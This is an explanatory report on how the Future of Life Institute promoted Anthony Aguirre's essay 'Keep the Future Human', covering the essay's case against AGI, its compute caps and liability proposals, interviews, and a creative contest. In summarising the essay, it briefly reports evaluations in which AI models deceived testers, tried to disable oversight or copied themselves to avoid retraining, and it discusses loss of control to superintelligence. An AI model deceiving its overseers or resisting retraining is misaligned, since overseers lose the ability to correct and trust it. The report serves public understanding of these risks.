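# How the Future of Life Institute promoted Anthony Aguirre's "Keep the Future Human"

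## What does "Keep the Future Human" argue, and who is behind it?

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay dated 5 March 2025, argues against building artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of tasks. Aguirre asks governments to block such systems with limits on computing power, strict legal liability and licensing, and he asks companies to build powerful tools that stay under human control instead. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded and helps lead, then promoted the argument to the public with a website, an interactive summary, a video, interviews and a creative contest.

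Aguirre is a theoretical cosmologist. The biography on the essay's home page, Keep The Future Human's *We must not build AI to replace humans*, describes him as Faggin Presidential Professor for the Physics of Information at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and as FLI's co-founder and executive director. He also helped create Metaculus, a website where people forecast developments in science and technology. By September 2026 he was FLI's chief executive, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026).

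Aguirre and four others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014, including the physicist Max Tegmark, now its president, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. FLI says on its home page that it aims to reduce extreme risks from transformative technologies. It works on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and it lobbies governments, makes grants and runs public campaigns. It had an endowment of $665.8 million in 2021, so a contest with a little over $100,000 in prizes was a small expense for it.

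Aguirre posted a first version of the essay on the preprint server arXiv on 17 November 2023, under the title *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. That version centered on hard limits on computation. By 2025 those limits were part of a larger package of proposals.

In the acknowledgements of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls the text his own opinion, compatible with FLI's position but not an official statement of it. The separation is slight, since he thanks Tegmark and Tallinn for comments on the manuscript and the *Keep the Future Human* website directs corrections to an FLI email address. He also says he used the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT for some editing and to look for weak points.

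### From AGI to loss of control

People use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) loosely. Aguirre ties it to three properties with the same initials: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is autonomous if it can carry out long tasks in the real world without much human oversight, general if it handles many kinds of task and learns new ones, and intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, is general, but he rates it weak on autonomy and intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at expert level but can't do anything else.

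Aguirre uses "AGI" for systems that are strong on all three. The full version would do essentially all human mental work at or above the level of top experts. He admits that this is a very high standard, since no single person meets it, and that it is closer to what a large group of leading experts could do together. He calls anything beyond that level superintelligence.

Aguirre's argument that AGI would replace people starts with how companies would make money from it. They can charge a modest fee for software that makes an employee faster, but something closer to a salary for software that does the employee's whole job. Wages make up a large share of the roughly $100 trillion world economy, and Aguirre thinks companies are after that money. He cites OpenAI's definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. He says weaker AI would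 still push some people out of their jobs, but only AGI can substitute for workers one for one.

Aguirre then turns to control, arguing that nobody knows how to make an AI system care about what people want rather than just act as if it does. He adds that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gather resources, gain influence and avoid being switched off. As evidence he points to evaluations in which existing models deceived their testers, tried to disable oversight or copied themselves elsewhere to avoid retraining. Those results show that the behaviour can occur, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would occur outside a test or how well future training might suppress it.

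Aguirre also argues that people could lose control even if AI behaves well. He imagines a chief executive whose competitors all use AGI aides that make faster and better decisions. She has to use one too, and its advice is repeatedly good, until her job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". Military commanders would face the same pressure. This argument would still hold if researchers made AI perfectly loyal, which makes it harder to dismiss than the story about rogue machines.

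Aguirre also worries that a country close to building loyal AGI would give its rivals a motive to sabotage the project or attack, because they would expect to face either an uncontrolled system or an unbeatable enemy. He argues that AGI would not stay at human level for long, because it could do AI research and help design its successors.

Aguirre argues that a person could not control a superintelligence, any more than a fern could control General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws included the fern's wishes, the two differ so much in speed and range of action that the word "control" would not apply. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory that, roughly, a controller needs as many knobs as the system has ways to vary. He says the conclusion "approaches a mathematical fact". In a footnote he explains that he hedges because the formal results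 are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics, and because he hopes that some very carefully built general system, using quite different methods, could have provable safety properties.

### What Tool AI would keep

Aguirre does not want to stop AI development. He favors what he calls Tool AI, powerful AI that stays under human control because it doesn't combine high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy. A tool might be highly intelligent and general but passive, answering questions and leaving the action to people, or it might be autonomous but narrow. Developers could also combine several limited components, both AI and ordinary software, into a larger system whose workings people can follow.

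Aguirre argues that people should make the important decisions. When a tool does act by itself, he wants its maker to offer a guarantee that states how likely it is to fail and justifies that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. For AI, he hopes formal verification will provide these guarantees, by using mathematical proof to show that a program has a given property, such as a working off-switch. Formal verification currently works only for short programs and simple properties.

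Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping at Tool AI. His best example is AlphaFold, which by his figures took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He argues that medicine already has plenty of biologists and chemists, and that they need better instruments. He concedes that cures would arrive later, which he considers a real drawback. But he still favors waiting until someone can build AGI safely, because people couldn't undo it if it went wrong.

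The proposal's main weakness is that the AI tools might not remain tools. Aguirre notes that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that can't easily be made autonomous. He expects large job losses even without AGI. When he asks whether society could manage such powerful tools, he answers "a clear...maybe".

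### The four measures

Two of the four measures rely on counting compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

The first measure is compute oversight, which would require developers to report the compute behind any model above 10²⁵ FLOP of training or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of running speed. They would start with good-faith quarterly estimates and later provide cryptographic proof. GPT-4 would already exceed the training threshold. Aguirre roughly equates the speed threshold to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 100 of its B200 chips, the newest in early 2025, worth some $5 million in total.

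Compute caps would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total or running one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The total includes the compute of any earlier model that helped to produce the new one, so a company could not avoid the cap by training a small model on a large one's output. The training cap is about fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4, and no existing system had reached it when Aguirre proposed it. The speed cap was tighter, since he estimates that OpenAI's o3 model would have needed about 10²⁰ FLOP/s to solve the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI test as fast as a competent person.

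He wants the chips themselves to enforce all this. Large clusters would stop working unless a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, regularly renewed their permission.

The compute caps are meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre grants that a cap probably won't prevent AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless the cap is quite low, and he relies on the other two measures for that.

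Enhanced liability would make everyone involved in building or operating AGI legally responsible for the harm it does, regardless of fault. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive, well below the compute caps or controllable. Aguirre hopes these terms would deter most companies from building AGI.

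Safety and security standards would sort systems into five risk tiers, from RT-0 to RT-4, mostly by how many of the three properties they are strong in. A system strong in none would face no requirements. A system strong in two would have to be registered before training, and would need outside audits and an approved safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low) before release. For AGI, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began, and release would require guarantees that include a kill switch nobody can remove. Only the top tier, for models above the compute caps, would be banned outright, and an international agreement could end that ban.

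The essay's demand is narrower than its slogans. Under these rules, a company could legally build AGI if it could prove that the system was safe and controllable, which Aguirre believes nobody can do at present.

### Rivals and efficient systems

Aguirre expects the objection most people make to a plan of this kind, that someone else will build the technology anyway. An American company that stops may lose to a Chinese one, and the Chinese government can reason the same way about the United States.

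His main reply is that countries have nothing to gain by winning the race. If AGI takes power away from whoever builds it, a government that understands this has its own reasons to stop, whatever its rivals do. He compares this situation with the late Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders came to see that even an unanswered nuclear strike would ruin the attacker, and began to sign serious arms reduction agreements.

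Aguirre also argues that inspectors would need the cooperation of only a few businesses, because one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the great majority of the chips, and a handful of companies such as Nvidia design them. In his example, the United States first asks companies to pause the largest training runs, tells other countries that the pause may end if they don't follow, and sets up a national registry within about a year. China and the other chip-making countries then negotiate a treaty and a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

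How useful this is depends on the first step, because inspection can reassure governments that already want to stop but can't make others want to. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great", but the Keep The Future Human website describes all four measures as politically feasible.

A second objection is that compute caps would miss efficient systems. Aguirre cites research showing that the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable AI, a system that took 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 would take about 10²⁵ by 2030, which is only the threshold for reporting. He accepts that at such a rate a cap "would not be a useful one for very long". Cheaper chips would make the problem worse by putting dangerous amounts of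 compute into ever smaller and more common machines.

Aguirre answers that the international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve, that liability and licensing don't depend on compute alone, and that a few years of delay are worth having anyway. This is reasonable, but his own figures rose between the two versions. In 2023 he left the cap open but suggested 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible line between human-competitive and superhuman AI. Sixteen months later he proposed a cap a hundred times higher. Regulators would have to lower the cap repeatedly, against an industry with strong reasons to want it higher.

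"Keep the Future Human" has ten chapters, four appendixes and well over a hundred footnotes, and many of the concessions that make it more careful than a manifesto are in the footnotes. The executive summary takes about ten minutes to read. The whole text takes two to three hours, according to the essay's website, which is far more time than most of the people FLI hoped to persuade would ever spend on it.

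## How did FLI present the essay to people who would not read it, and how many did it reach?

FLI presented the argument at several lengths. A visitor could read the home page in a couple of minutes, click through an interactive summary, watch a video, spend ten minutes on an executive summary, or go on to the ten chapters and the PDF. The shorter written versions keep the warning and the list of remedies but omit most of the numbers and most of the passages where Aguirre admits that parts of the plan might fail.

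### The website

FLI opens the Keep The Future Human home page with the sentence "We must not build AI to replace humans." It then tells visitors that humanity is on the brink of AGI that exceeds human intelligence, and that unchecked development will "almost inevitably" lead to human replacement. Next, it asks them to sign up for updates, before it describes the policies it wants governments to adopt.

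Visitors get one line on each of the four measures FLI wants, with no figures. The line on compute caps, for example, mentions firm limits that the law and the chips themselves would enforce, but not what those limits would be.

Cutting the discussion of 10²⁷ FLOP was sensible, since few people would stay for it. Leaving out the objections does more harm. FLI doesn't mention on the page that other countries might carry on regardless, or that better algorithms would make the caps less effective over time. Readers who come across either objection elsewhere won't know that Aguirre has an answer to it.

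The page keeps an important condition from the essay. FLI writes that nobody should build systems combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy "until we can guarantee they are secure". A visitor who reads only the headline would not know that the ban is conditional.

Three endorsements follow. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, summarizes the essay as saying that creating AGI is suicidal, that people are doing it for the benefits, and that they can have those benefits without it. "So let's not," he concludes. This is probably the clearest short version of the argument on the site, but it omits the condition about security. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, calls the essay "the most actionable approach to AI". Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises it for protecting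 national security while driving innovation. None of the three says whether a particular cap or liability rule would work.

The interactive summary is a click-through version of the essay's argument. FLI promoted it almost as heavily as the essay itself. Its March 2025 newsletter, *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*, linked to the summary twice, both times beside a link to the full text.

Readers first get detailed reasons in the *Executive summary*. Aguirre explains why AI systems are hard to predict, describes what drives companies and countries to race, and lists five dangers: concentrated power, mass disruption, catastrophes, war between major powers, and AI that improves itself beyond anyone's control. He gives each of the four measures a paragraph. He also cites forecasts on Metaculus, the website he helped create, that give a 25% chance of AGI within one to two years and 50% within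 two to five. Both figures are for AGI "by some definition", which does not closely match his own very demanding definition.

The summary still omits the compute thresholds and risk tiers, and Aguirre sends readers to the full document for those. He keeps the admission that Tool AI would be "highly disruptive" and leaves open the possibility that humanity will one day choose to build more powerful systems, once it knows how to do so safely.

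For people willing to read further, Keep The Future Human has a page that suggests starting with the background chapters, then those on why AGI may come soon, then the proposal. The one-line descriptions are more casual than the chapters themselves. According to one, "things could get ugly" if companies build AGI very soon. The description of chapter 9 offers all of AI's benefits "without the risks", which is more than Aguirre promises in the essay.

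The 62-page PDF includes the appendixes, where Aguirre details the compute accounting and the liability rules. FLI also produced a limited-edition paperback, which it offered to winners of the *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest*.

The short versions also make it less clear whose proposal this is. Aguirre says in the acknowledgements that he is not stating the Future of Life Institute's official position, but the institute introduced the essay on its main website under the words "Our plan to keep humans in control". Far more people will have seen a line like that than will have read the acknowledgements.

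### A video called "We Can't Stop AI"

On 6 March 2025, the day after the essay's date, FLI released an explainer video, *We Can't Stop AI – Here's What To Do Instead*. The title sounds as if it accepts that AGI is inevitable, a view Aguirre opposes. In his last chapter, *The choice before us*, he calls this supposed inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". In a closing note to readers, he says that stories of inevitability leave people disempowered and unable to see the alternatives.

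The video's title is consistent with the essay only if "AI" and "AGI" mean different things. FLI makes this distinction on the home page, where it writes that people can't prevent AI systems in general from appearing and shouldn't want to, because the benefits are so large. On this reading, Tool AI is "what to do instead". The wording may have been meant to attract people who already think resistance is hopeless. But most people who scroll past a video see only its title, and here they would read that AI can't be stopped.

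### Podcasts and a sponsored stage

Aguirre spent much of that March talking about the essay. On 9 March he appeared at an FLI-sponsored event that the news company Axios held during the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. Axios journalists interviewed Senator Mike Rounds, Sarah Bird of Microsoft and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Aguirre spoke in a separate slot, and Axios' *"AI is here to stay" and it can make lives better* (2025) puts his remarks at the bottom, labelled as sponsored content.

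Aguirre told the audience that almost every technology in history had been a tool, but AGI "is a competitor". The other speakers were calmer. The headline came from Rounds, and Toner said the most likely outcome was very radical change spread over five to fifteen years, which would leave time to act. FLI's newsletter said Aguirre had "joined Axios for a talk" but did not mention that FLI was the sponsor. FLI re-released the session as a video on 11 September, eight days after launching the contest.

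FLI's own podcast gave him much more time. The episode, *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), came out on 13 March and runs for 81 minutes, about twenty of them on how governments could slow AI down and monitor it. Ten minutes go to a technical problem that none of the short versions raises, whether reasoning models undermine compute governance. These models get better answers by calculating for longer when someone asks them a question. A company could therefore make a system more capable without a bigger training run, and a cap on training alone would miss it. (The essay also has a cap on running speed.)

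Aguirre met more resistance on *Intelligent Machines*, a technology podcast from the network TWiT. The network's write-up, *Beyond Tool AI*, is labeled "AI-created, human-edited", so its account of the conversation may be slightly imprecise. Co-host Paris Martineau challenged his confidence that companies could build superintelligence at all. Aguirre replied that they were putting more money and talent into it than had ever gone into any other endeavor, and that AI kept improving on every measure. He put the chance of autonomous general intelligence at "nearly 100%" on the current path.

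He then reduced the argument to three options. People can decline to build such systems, build them and keep them under strict control, or build them without control and make sure they share human values. He said that people only know how to do the first. This is a good way to put the case to a stranger because it doesn't depend on a story about how a disaster would happen.

Leo Laporte, another host, raised the Manhattan Project, whose scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. Aguirre answered that no such enemy exists today and that "we could easily not build these things". He had already given a stronger answer in the essay for people who worry about China. The essay treats fear of rival countries as one of the main forces behind the AI race, and proposes a treaty and an international agency to deal with it.

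Aguirre was still giving interviews on 31 July, the date of his episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking. In it, he distinguished between whether an AI is under human control and whether it wants what humans want, which people often confuse. He said that employees may carry out a chief executive's orders even if they disagree with her about everything.

In episode 62 of *For Humanity*, a podcast about the risks of AI, the host asked Aguirre why FLI was not spending more of its funds on mass media. The question was fair because FLI had held hundreds of millions of dollars a few years earlier but was promoting its director's main proposal largely through a website, its own newsletter and podcast interviews.

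In March 2025 FLI opened the Digital Media Accelerator, a fund for people who make YouTube explainers, TikTok series, podcasts and newsletters about AI risk, and gave limited public awareness as the reason. By 2026 it was also running a national advertising campaign in the United States, with a broader message than the essay's. According to FLI's *Communications* page, the campaign is called Protect What's Human and calls for "commonsense regulation" to keep AI safe.

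### How many people it reached

FLI has published very little about how many people it reached. It has released no traffic figures for the website and no count of people who used the interactive summary or signed up through the home page. Its own pages for the video, the podcast episode and the Axios recording give no view or play counts.

FLI publishes audience figures when they are impressive. On its outreach page, it reports more than 75 million combined views for two short films about autonomous weapons, but it gives no figure for the essay, which appears in the page's list of projects. FLI would probably have mentioned a large audience, though the missing figure doesn't show that few people saw the essay.

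The most reliable count comes from SSRN, an online repository of research papers, where the record for *Keep the Future Human* showed 5,735 abstract views and 1,354 downloads by June 2026. The record goes back to November 2023, so both totals include people who came for the earlier version, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. They also leave out anyone who read or downloaded the essay on its own website, where FLI was sending people, so the true readership could be many times larger.

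The essay seems to have received little press coverage. In its March newsletter, FLI reported that the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and *Politico* had covered its recommendations for President Trump's AI Action Plan. For the essay, it listed only the session it had sponsored and the *Intelligent Machines* interview.

The fullest retelling that month came from Project Liberty, an organization that campaigns to give people more say over technology. Its 25 March newsletter, *Should we slow the development of AI?* (2025), covered the risks the essay describes, Tool AI and the four measures. It also gave opposing views more space than FLI's short versions do, including the investor Marc Andreessen's view that any slowdown in AI "will cost lives". Project Liberty disclosed in the newsletter that FLI belongs to its alliance of partner organizations, so this was hardly independent coverage.

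The other numbers come from FLI's monthly newsletter. FLI claimed more than 44,000 subscribers in March 2025, so about that many people should have received the announcement of the essay. They may not have read it, and it was the second item, after the Action Plan recommendations. Subscribers had also already chosen to hear from FLI, so they were not quite the general audience that the website and video were for.

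By December FLI was claiming more than 70,000 subscribers, according to *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). That is an increase of around 26,000 in nine months, but no evidence links it to the essay. FLI's other work in that time included an October statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the broadcaster Steve Bannon were among the first to sign it. In December FLI published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades the leading companies on their safety practices, and Reuters, the *Los Angeles Times* and others covered it. Public interest in AI was also growing. FLI hasn't said how many subscribers came through the essay's home page, which would settle at least part of the question.

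### New Orleans

FLI used the essay's title again for a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026. The list of participants has about a hundred people, including FLI staff and the event organizers. FLI published the list on the essay's web domain, on the same page as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

The attendees mostly ran organizations, and they came from groups that seldom work together. They included two people from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the technology editor of Bannon's program *War Room*. The executive director of Progressive Democrats of America also came, along with staff from the American Civil Liberties Union and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation. A rabbi and the head of AI governance at the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints attended. Joann Bogard, whose 15-year-old son died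 after a "choking challenge" that had spread on social media, represented a parents' group. Groups that had warned about superintelligence for years, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI US, made up only a small part of the list.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration came out of this meeting. Marianna Richardson, communications director of the G20 Interfaith Forum, wrote in a blog post also titled *Keep the Future Human* that Aguirre opened the meeting by criticizing what he called a "race to replace" people and asked the participants to produce a declaration before they left. The organizers introduced the declaration at the end, and FLI announced it publicly on 4 March 2026, almost exactly a year after the essay.

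The principles keep parts of the essay. The signatories want off-switches on powerful AI, legal liability for developers, criminal penalties for some executives, and independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them. But the principles don't mention compute, so they leave out two of Aguirre's four measures. The outright prohibition covers superintelligence, not AGI, and would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. Much of the rest covers subjects the essay treats briefly or not at all, such as chatbots that form emotional bonds with children, and the privacy of people's mental states.

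## How did the creative contest work?

By September 2025, FLI had been promoting the essay for six months, mostly through its own website, newsletter and podcast. Through the creative contest, it offered other people money to retell the argument in their own way to their own audiences. FLI would pay only the winners, but everyone who entered seriously would have to learn the argument, and the losers could publish their work too.

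### Rules and timetable

FLI launched the contest on 3 September 2025 and took submissions from 1 to 30 November. It told entrants to expect results in early December and a public announcement in mid-December.

The rules in the *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* let people of any age and from any country enter, alone or in a team, as long as FLI could send them prize money if they won. Winners under 18 had to name a sponsor to receive the money. Every piece needed an English version. Entrants could submit any number of pieces but win only one prize.

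Entrants could use any digital medium. FLI suggested a video essay, a comic book, a tycoon-style video game about superintelligence, a plank for a political party's platform, and the diagrams that Aguirre's essay "should have had but didn't". It also suggested a short story about someone in 2050 looking back on how humanity reached a good future. Kayode Adekoya followed that suggestion in *When the Machines Remembered Us*, in which an economist in Lagos in 2050 remembers how the world moved from near-chaos to cooperation.

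Entries could take no more than 20 minutes to watch, play or read, which FLI equated to about 3,500 words. FLI may have added this limit because of its previous contest, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), which had none. That contest honored an 80-minute animated film, and the judge Eddy Altmann wrote that he "struggled to stay engaged". Another judge gave a 34-minute video a lower score for accessibility because of its length.

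Entrants could use AI but had to declare it. They rated their use from 0 ("not even spellcheck") to 10 (AI generated the whole submission) and described it in one sentence. FLI set no maximum, so an entirely AI-generated piece could in principle have won. This policy is consistent with Aguirre's views, since he objects to AGI but not to AI tools, and he used chatbots to help edit the essay.

### What the judges looked for

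Aguirre and his colleagues at FLI judged the entries themselves, using three criteria.

The first was engagement with the essay and with FLI's goals for the contest. Entrants had to show they understood Aguirre's main ideas, and FLI advised them to read the full text before choosing what to make. They also had to help the ideas reach more people, get others to think about them more deeply, start public discussion, and motivate action "to further the ideas".

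That last goal made this an advocacy contest. Someone who thought Aguirre was wrong could have shown a close understanding of the essay and started plenty of discussion, but could hardly have motivated people to further his ideas. Aguirre was also a judge. FLI was open about what it wanted, describing the essay on the contest page as "a message that our world desperately needs to hear".

The second criterion, creative execution, rewarded craft. The third, "accessibility and portability", rewarded pieces that many kinds of people could easily find and enjoy. For this criterion, the judges also considered the title, the thumbnail and the entrant's distribution plan, an optional document that named an audience and a channel for reaching it. FLI advised people to choose a specific audience, because a broad one is harder to reach. The judges had reason to prefer a video whose maker already had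 a following over an equally good one whose maker did not.

FLI's 2024 contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, scored entries on scientific accuracy and plausibility, because FLI thought an unrealistic story was unlikely to make people take the risks seriously. Its reading list included three pieces by people who doubted the danger or criticized the case for it, and FLI suggested that entrants answer some of these arguments. FLI dropped the accuracy and plausibility criterion in 2025. Judges could mark an entry down for misreading Aguirre, but they had no separate score for whether its claims about AI were true.

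### Prizes and other payments

FLI offered five grand prizes of $10,000 and ten runner-up prizes of $5,000, for a total of $100,000. It said it might add up to five special prizes of $2,500, such as prizes for the best explainer, the best hopeful vision of the future or the best entry by people under 21.

In the end, FLI gave nine special prizes. In its December newsletter, it put the total prize money at "over $100,000" but did not say how much the nine winners received. At the advertised rate, the special prizes would have come to $22,500, for a total of $122,500.

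FLI also paid people to recruit other entrants. Anyone who referred a new person would get a $30 Amazon voucher once that person, alone or in a team, had completed a "sincere" submission. Newcomers named whoever had told them about the contest, so there was no referral code. FLI paid for each person referred, so someone who brought in a team of five could earn $150. The newcomers didn't need to know anything about AI.

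Winners with a strong distribution plan could get a further $500 or more to promote their work. In *Paper Clip Apocalypse*, an appeal on the charitable fundraising site Manifund, a group of musicians reported receiving $500 from the contest for marketing. They had written their song for the contest and were seeking money for a music video and a short documentary. FLI also promised winners hoodies, T-shirts or baseball caps with the essay's name on them.

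FLI also required winners to keep their pieces offline until the last 48 hours before the public announcement, then publish them on their own channels. It would disqualify anyone who published earlier. If everyone followed the rule, two dozen works on the same theme would appear within two days, just as FLI told its subscribers about them.

The drawback was that FLI had to choose the winners before the public had seen anything. The judges could read a plan for reaching an audience but couldn't check whether it had worked, and the prize didn't depend on how many people watched the video.

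### Comparison with the earlier contests

FLI had run two similar contests. The figures for the first come from FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* page.

| | Worldbuilding, 2022 | Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | Keep The Future Human, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Design a hopeful world in 2045 | Explain superintelligence and its risks | Spread the essay's ideas |
| Entries | 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries | More than 180 submissions | More than 300 submissions |
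| Prize money | Up to $100,000 | $70,000 | Over $100,000 |
| Judging | Judges, after a month of public feedback | Nine judges, one of them from FLI | Aguirre and FLI colleagues |

In the 2022 contest, which had almost the opposite premise, entrants had to imagine a world where AGI had existed for at least five years and things were going well. Aguirre helped present it with his colleague Anna Yelizarova. She said in *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* that FLI was "not pushing for any particular future", but by 2025 FLI was pushing for one.

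The first contest also took far more work to enter. Each team had to supply two events and one statistic for every year from 2022 to 2045, two short stories, answers to 14 questions, and a piece of art, music or video. In 2025, a single short story was enough. The difference between 144 teams and 300 submissions is therefore very weak evidence of how interested people were.

The 2024 contest is a fairer comparison, because both times FLI gave people about three months and accepted almost any medium. Submissions rose by roughly two-thirds in 2025, but the advertised prize money doubled, from $50,000 to $100,000. (FLI added a $20,000 grand prize in 2024 only after seeing Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*.) Excluding vouchers and merchandise, FLI advertised about $280 in prizes for each submission it received in 2024 and about $330 in 2025. The chance of winning also improved, as six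 entries won money in 2024, about one in thirty, and there was about one prize for every thirteen submissions in 2025, with 24 prizes in total.

Because of those changes, the rise in entries doesn't show that the public had become more interested in AI risk, or that Aguirre's essay drew more interest than superintelligence in general. The number of participants may not have risen at all, since both contests allowed multiple entries per person. FLI's results newsletter didn't give the number of entrants, countries or vouchers. The number of vouchers would have helped show how much of the increase FLI had paid for.

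FLI got at least 300 pieces of work out of a long policy essay, a much narrower subject than the one it set in 2024. Some of that work probably would not have existed without the contest. Nick Shapiro, who won a grand prize for a game, wrote in *A Browser Game About AI Safety* that he had wanted to make this kind of game for a while "but never got around to it".

Shapiro was already worried about AI. He described himself as a longtime reader of LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing the dangers of superintelligence. The lyricist behind *A Song for a Better Future with AI* had argued since 2023 that people could have an amazing future without AGI, and applied immediately on hearing of the contest. News of the contest also spread more widely, perhaps through FLI's own efforts. Notices appeared on an effective altruism opportunities board and on Graphic Competitions, a general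 listing site for design contests. It's unclear how many entrants were new to the subject, but FLI mainly needed entrants who could reach unpersuaded people, and a game designer already convinced of the dangers may do that better than a newcomer.

### The appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum

FLI also advertised the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good. In its post, FLI (2025) described a contest for digital media "that raises awareness of AI existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The contest page emphasized the essay's ideas and real-world action more than the post did.

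The wording suited the forum, where most readers know the term and many already worry about AI. It would probably work less well on the wider public that FLI wanted the entries to reach. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Aguirre's essay has plenty about jobs, so entrants could start from that more common worry.

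FLI asked forum readers to help spread the word because the contest's impact "really depends on getting it seen by the right people". By December the post had 25 points and no comments. The post for the previous year's contest, *Announcing Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), had 17 points and also no comments.

FLI's 2022 post about worldbuilding was the exception, drawing 55 comments, some of them harsh. Several people thought a world with five years of AGI and no upheaval was implausible. One asked readers to imagine a contest in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. The commenter argued that writers would have made the virus less infectious and the vaccines better, and that anyone who based a real response on those stories would have planned badly. Another commenter, Czynski, said the phrase "pure propaganda" described the contest precisely, because FLI was asking for nice-sounding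 futures unrelated to where the world was going. An FLI representative replied to the COVID comment that the organizers would consider changing the rules to emphasize good choices over good luck.

The charge of propaganda fits the 2025 contest better, because FLI left the setting open but prescribed the conclusion. In 2022 it had fixed the setting but let entrants decide how the world had got there. Nobody on the forum made the charge again, perhaps because readers agreed with the conclusion this time, or perhaps because they had less to argue with. FLI's 2025 post was basically an advertisement, whereas in 2022 it had explained its reasoning at length.

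### Paying for likes

In March 2026 FLI tried a cheaper method on a different essay, *AI vs. Cancer* by Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program. The essay examines why AI companies haven't delivered the cancer cures they talk about and proposes another way to use the technology. In its newsletter *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, FLI offered a $100 gift card for any meme about the essay that got at least 1,000 likes on Instagram or X before 20 April. The most-liked meme would earn $500, and the FLI team's favorite $250. Entrants had to mention the essay alongside their meme and tag FLI, according to mmfli's Effective Altruism Forum post, which got 6 points and no comments.

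For memes, FLI paid a basic reward of at most ten cents a like, and nothing for a meme that few people liked. In the creative contest, judges instead chose the best work, and FLI hoped that an audience would follow. Paying for likes avoids spending money on good work that nobody sees, but it favors accounts that are already popular. A joke about AI companies could also easily get 1,000 likes from people who never learn what Javorsky is proposing. Only the $250 prize allowed FLI to judge for itself which meme was best.

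## What did the winners make of the essay, and who saw their work?

FLI announced the results in December 2025. The judges gave three of the five grand prizes to games, one to an animated video and one to a short story. FLI briefly described each winner in its monthly newsletter, but it was promoting the works, so its descriptions are more reliable on content than on quality. Nick Shapiro's browser game is the easiest to examine closely because he also explained it in a LessWrong post, where players gave him feedback.

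### Running an AI lab

Shapiro's *The Choice Before Us* shares its title with the essay's last chapter. It is an incremental game, in which players click to collect something and spend it on upgrades that bring it in faster and faster. A well-known example is *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 browser game by Frank Lantz in which the player is an AI that turns the whole universe into paperclips.

In Shapiro's game, the player runs a small AI research lab. As the lab grows, a rival appears. If the player builds too slowly, the rival steals the lab's resources. If the player builds too fast without working on alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people want), everyone loses.

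Late in the game, a possible AI safety framework emerges, and the player can support or oppose it. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat, and the authorities will shut the rival down. The player is still under pressure, because by then the world has begun to depend on the lab's medicines, materials and climate technology. The player wins by building Tool AI, which has a limited scope and helps people without replacing them.

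The interface may also start to misbehave as the player's AI gets more powerful. Shapiro warned readers that this was deliberate, because he wanted misaligned AI to feel "real and a little unsettling, not abstract".

One player on LessWrong liked "the small realisation" that they had been unlocking autonomy, generality and intelligence separately, and boosting each one to level up. This design is probably the cleverest known use of the essay by any winner. Aguirre needs several examples to explain why the combination matters. In the game, a player can get close to AGI without ever deciding to build it, just by buying the next useful upgrade. But separate upgrades make the three properties look easier to keep apart than Aguirre thinks they are.

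The safety framework works better in the game than anyone could expect in real life. Aguirre devotes much of his proposal to how inspectors would catch cheats and why rival countries would agree to take part, and he admits that the historical record isn't encouraging. In the game, the rival cheats and disappears, so a cynical player might support the framework to get rid of a competitor, as critics of AI regulation often accuse the leading companies of doing.

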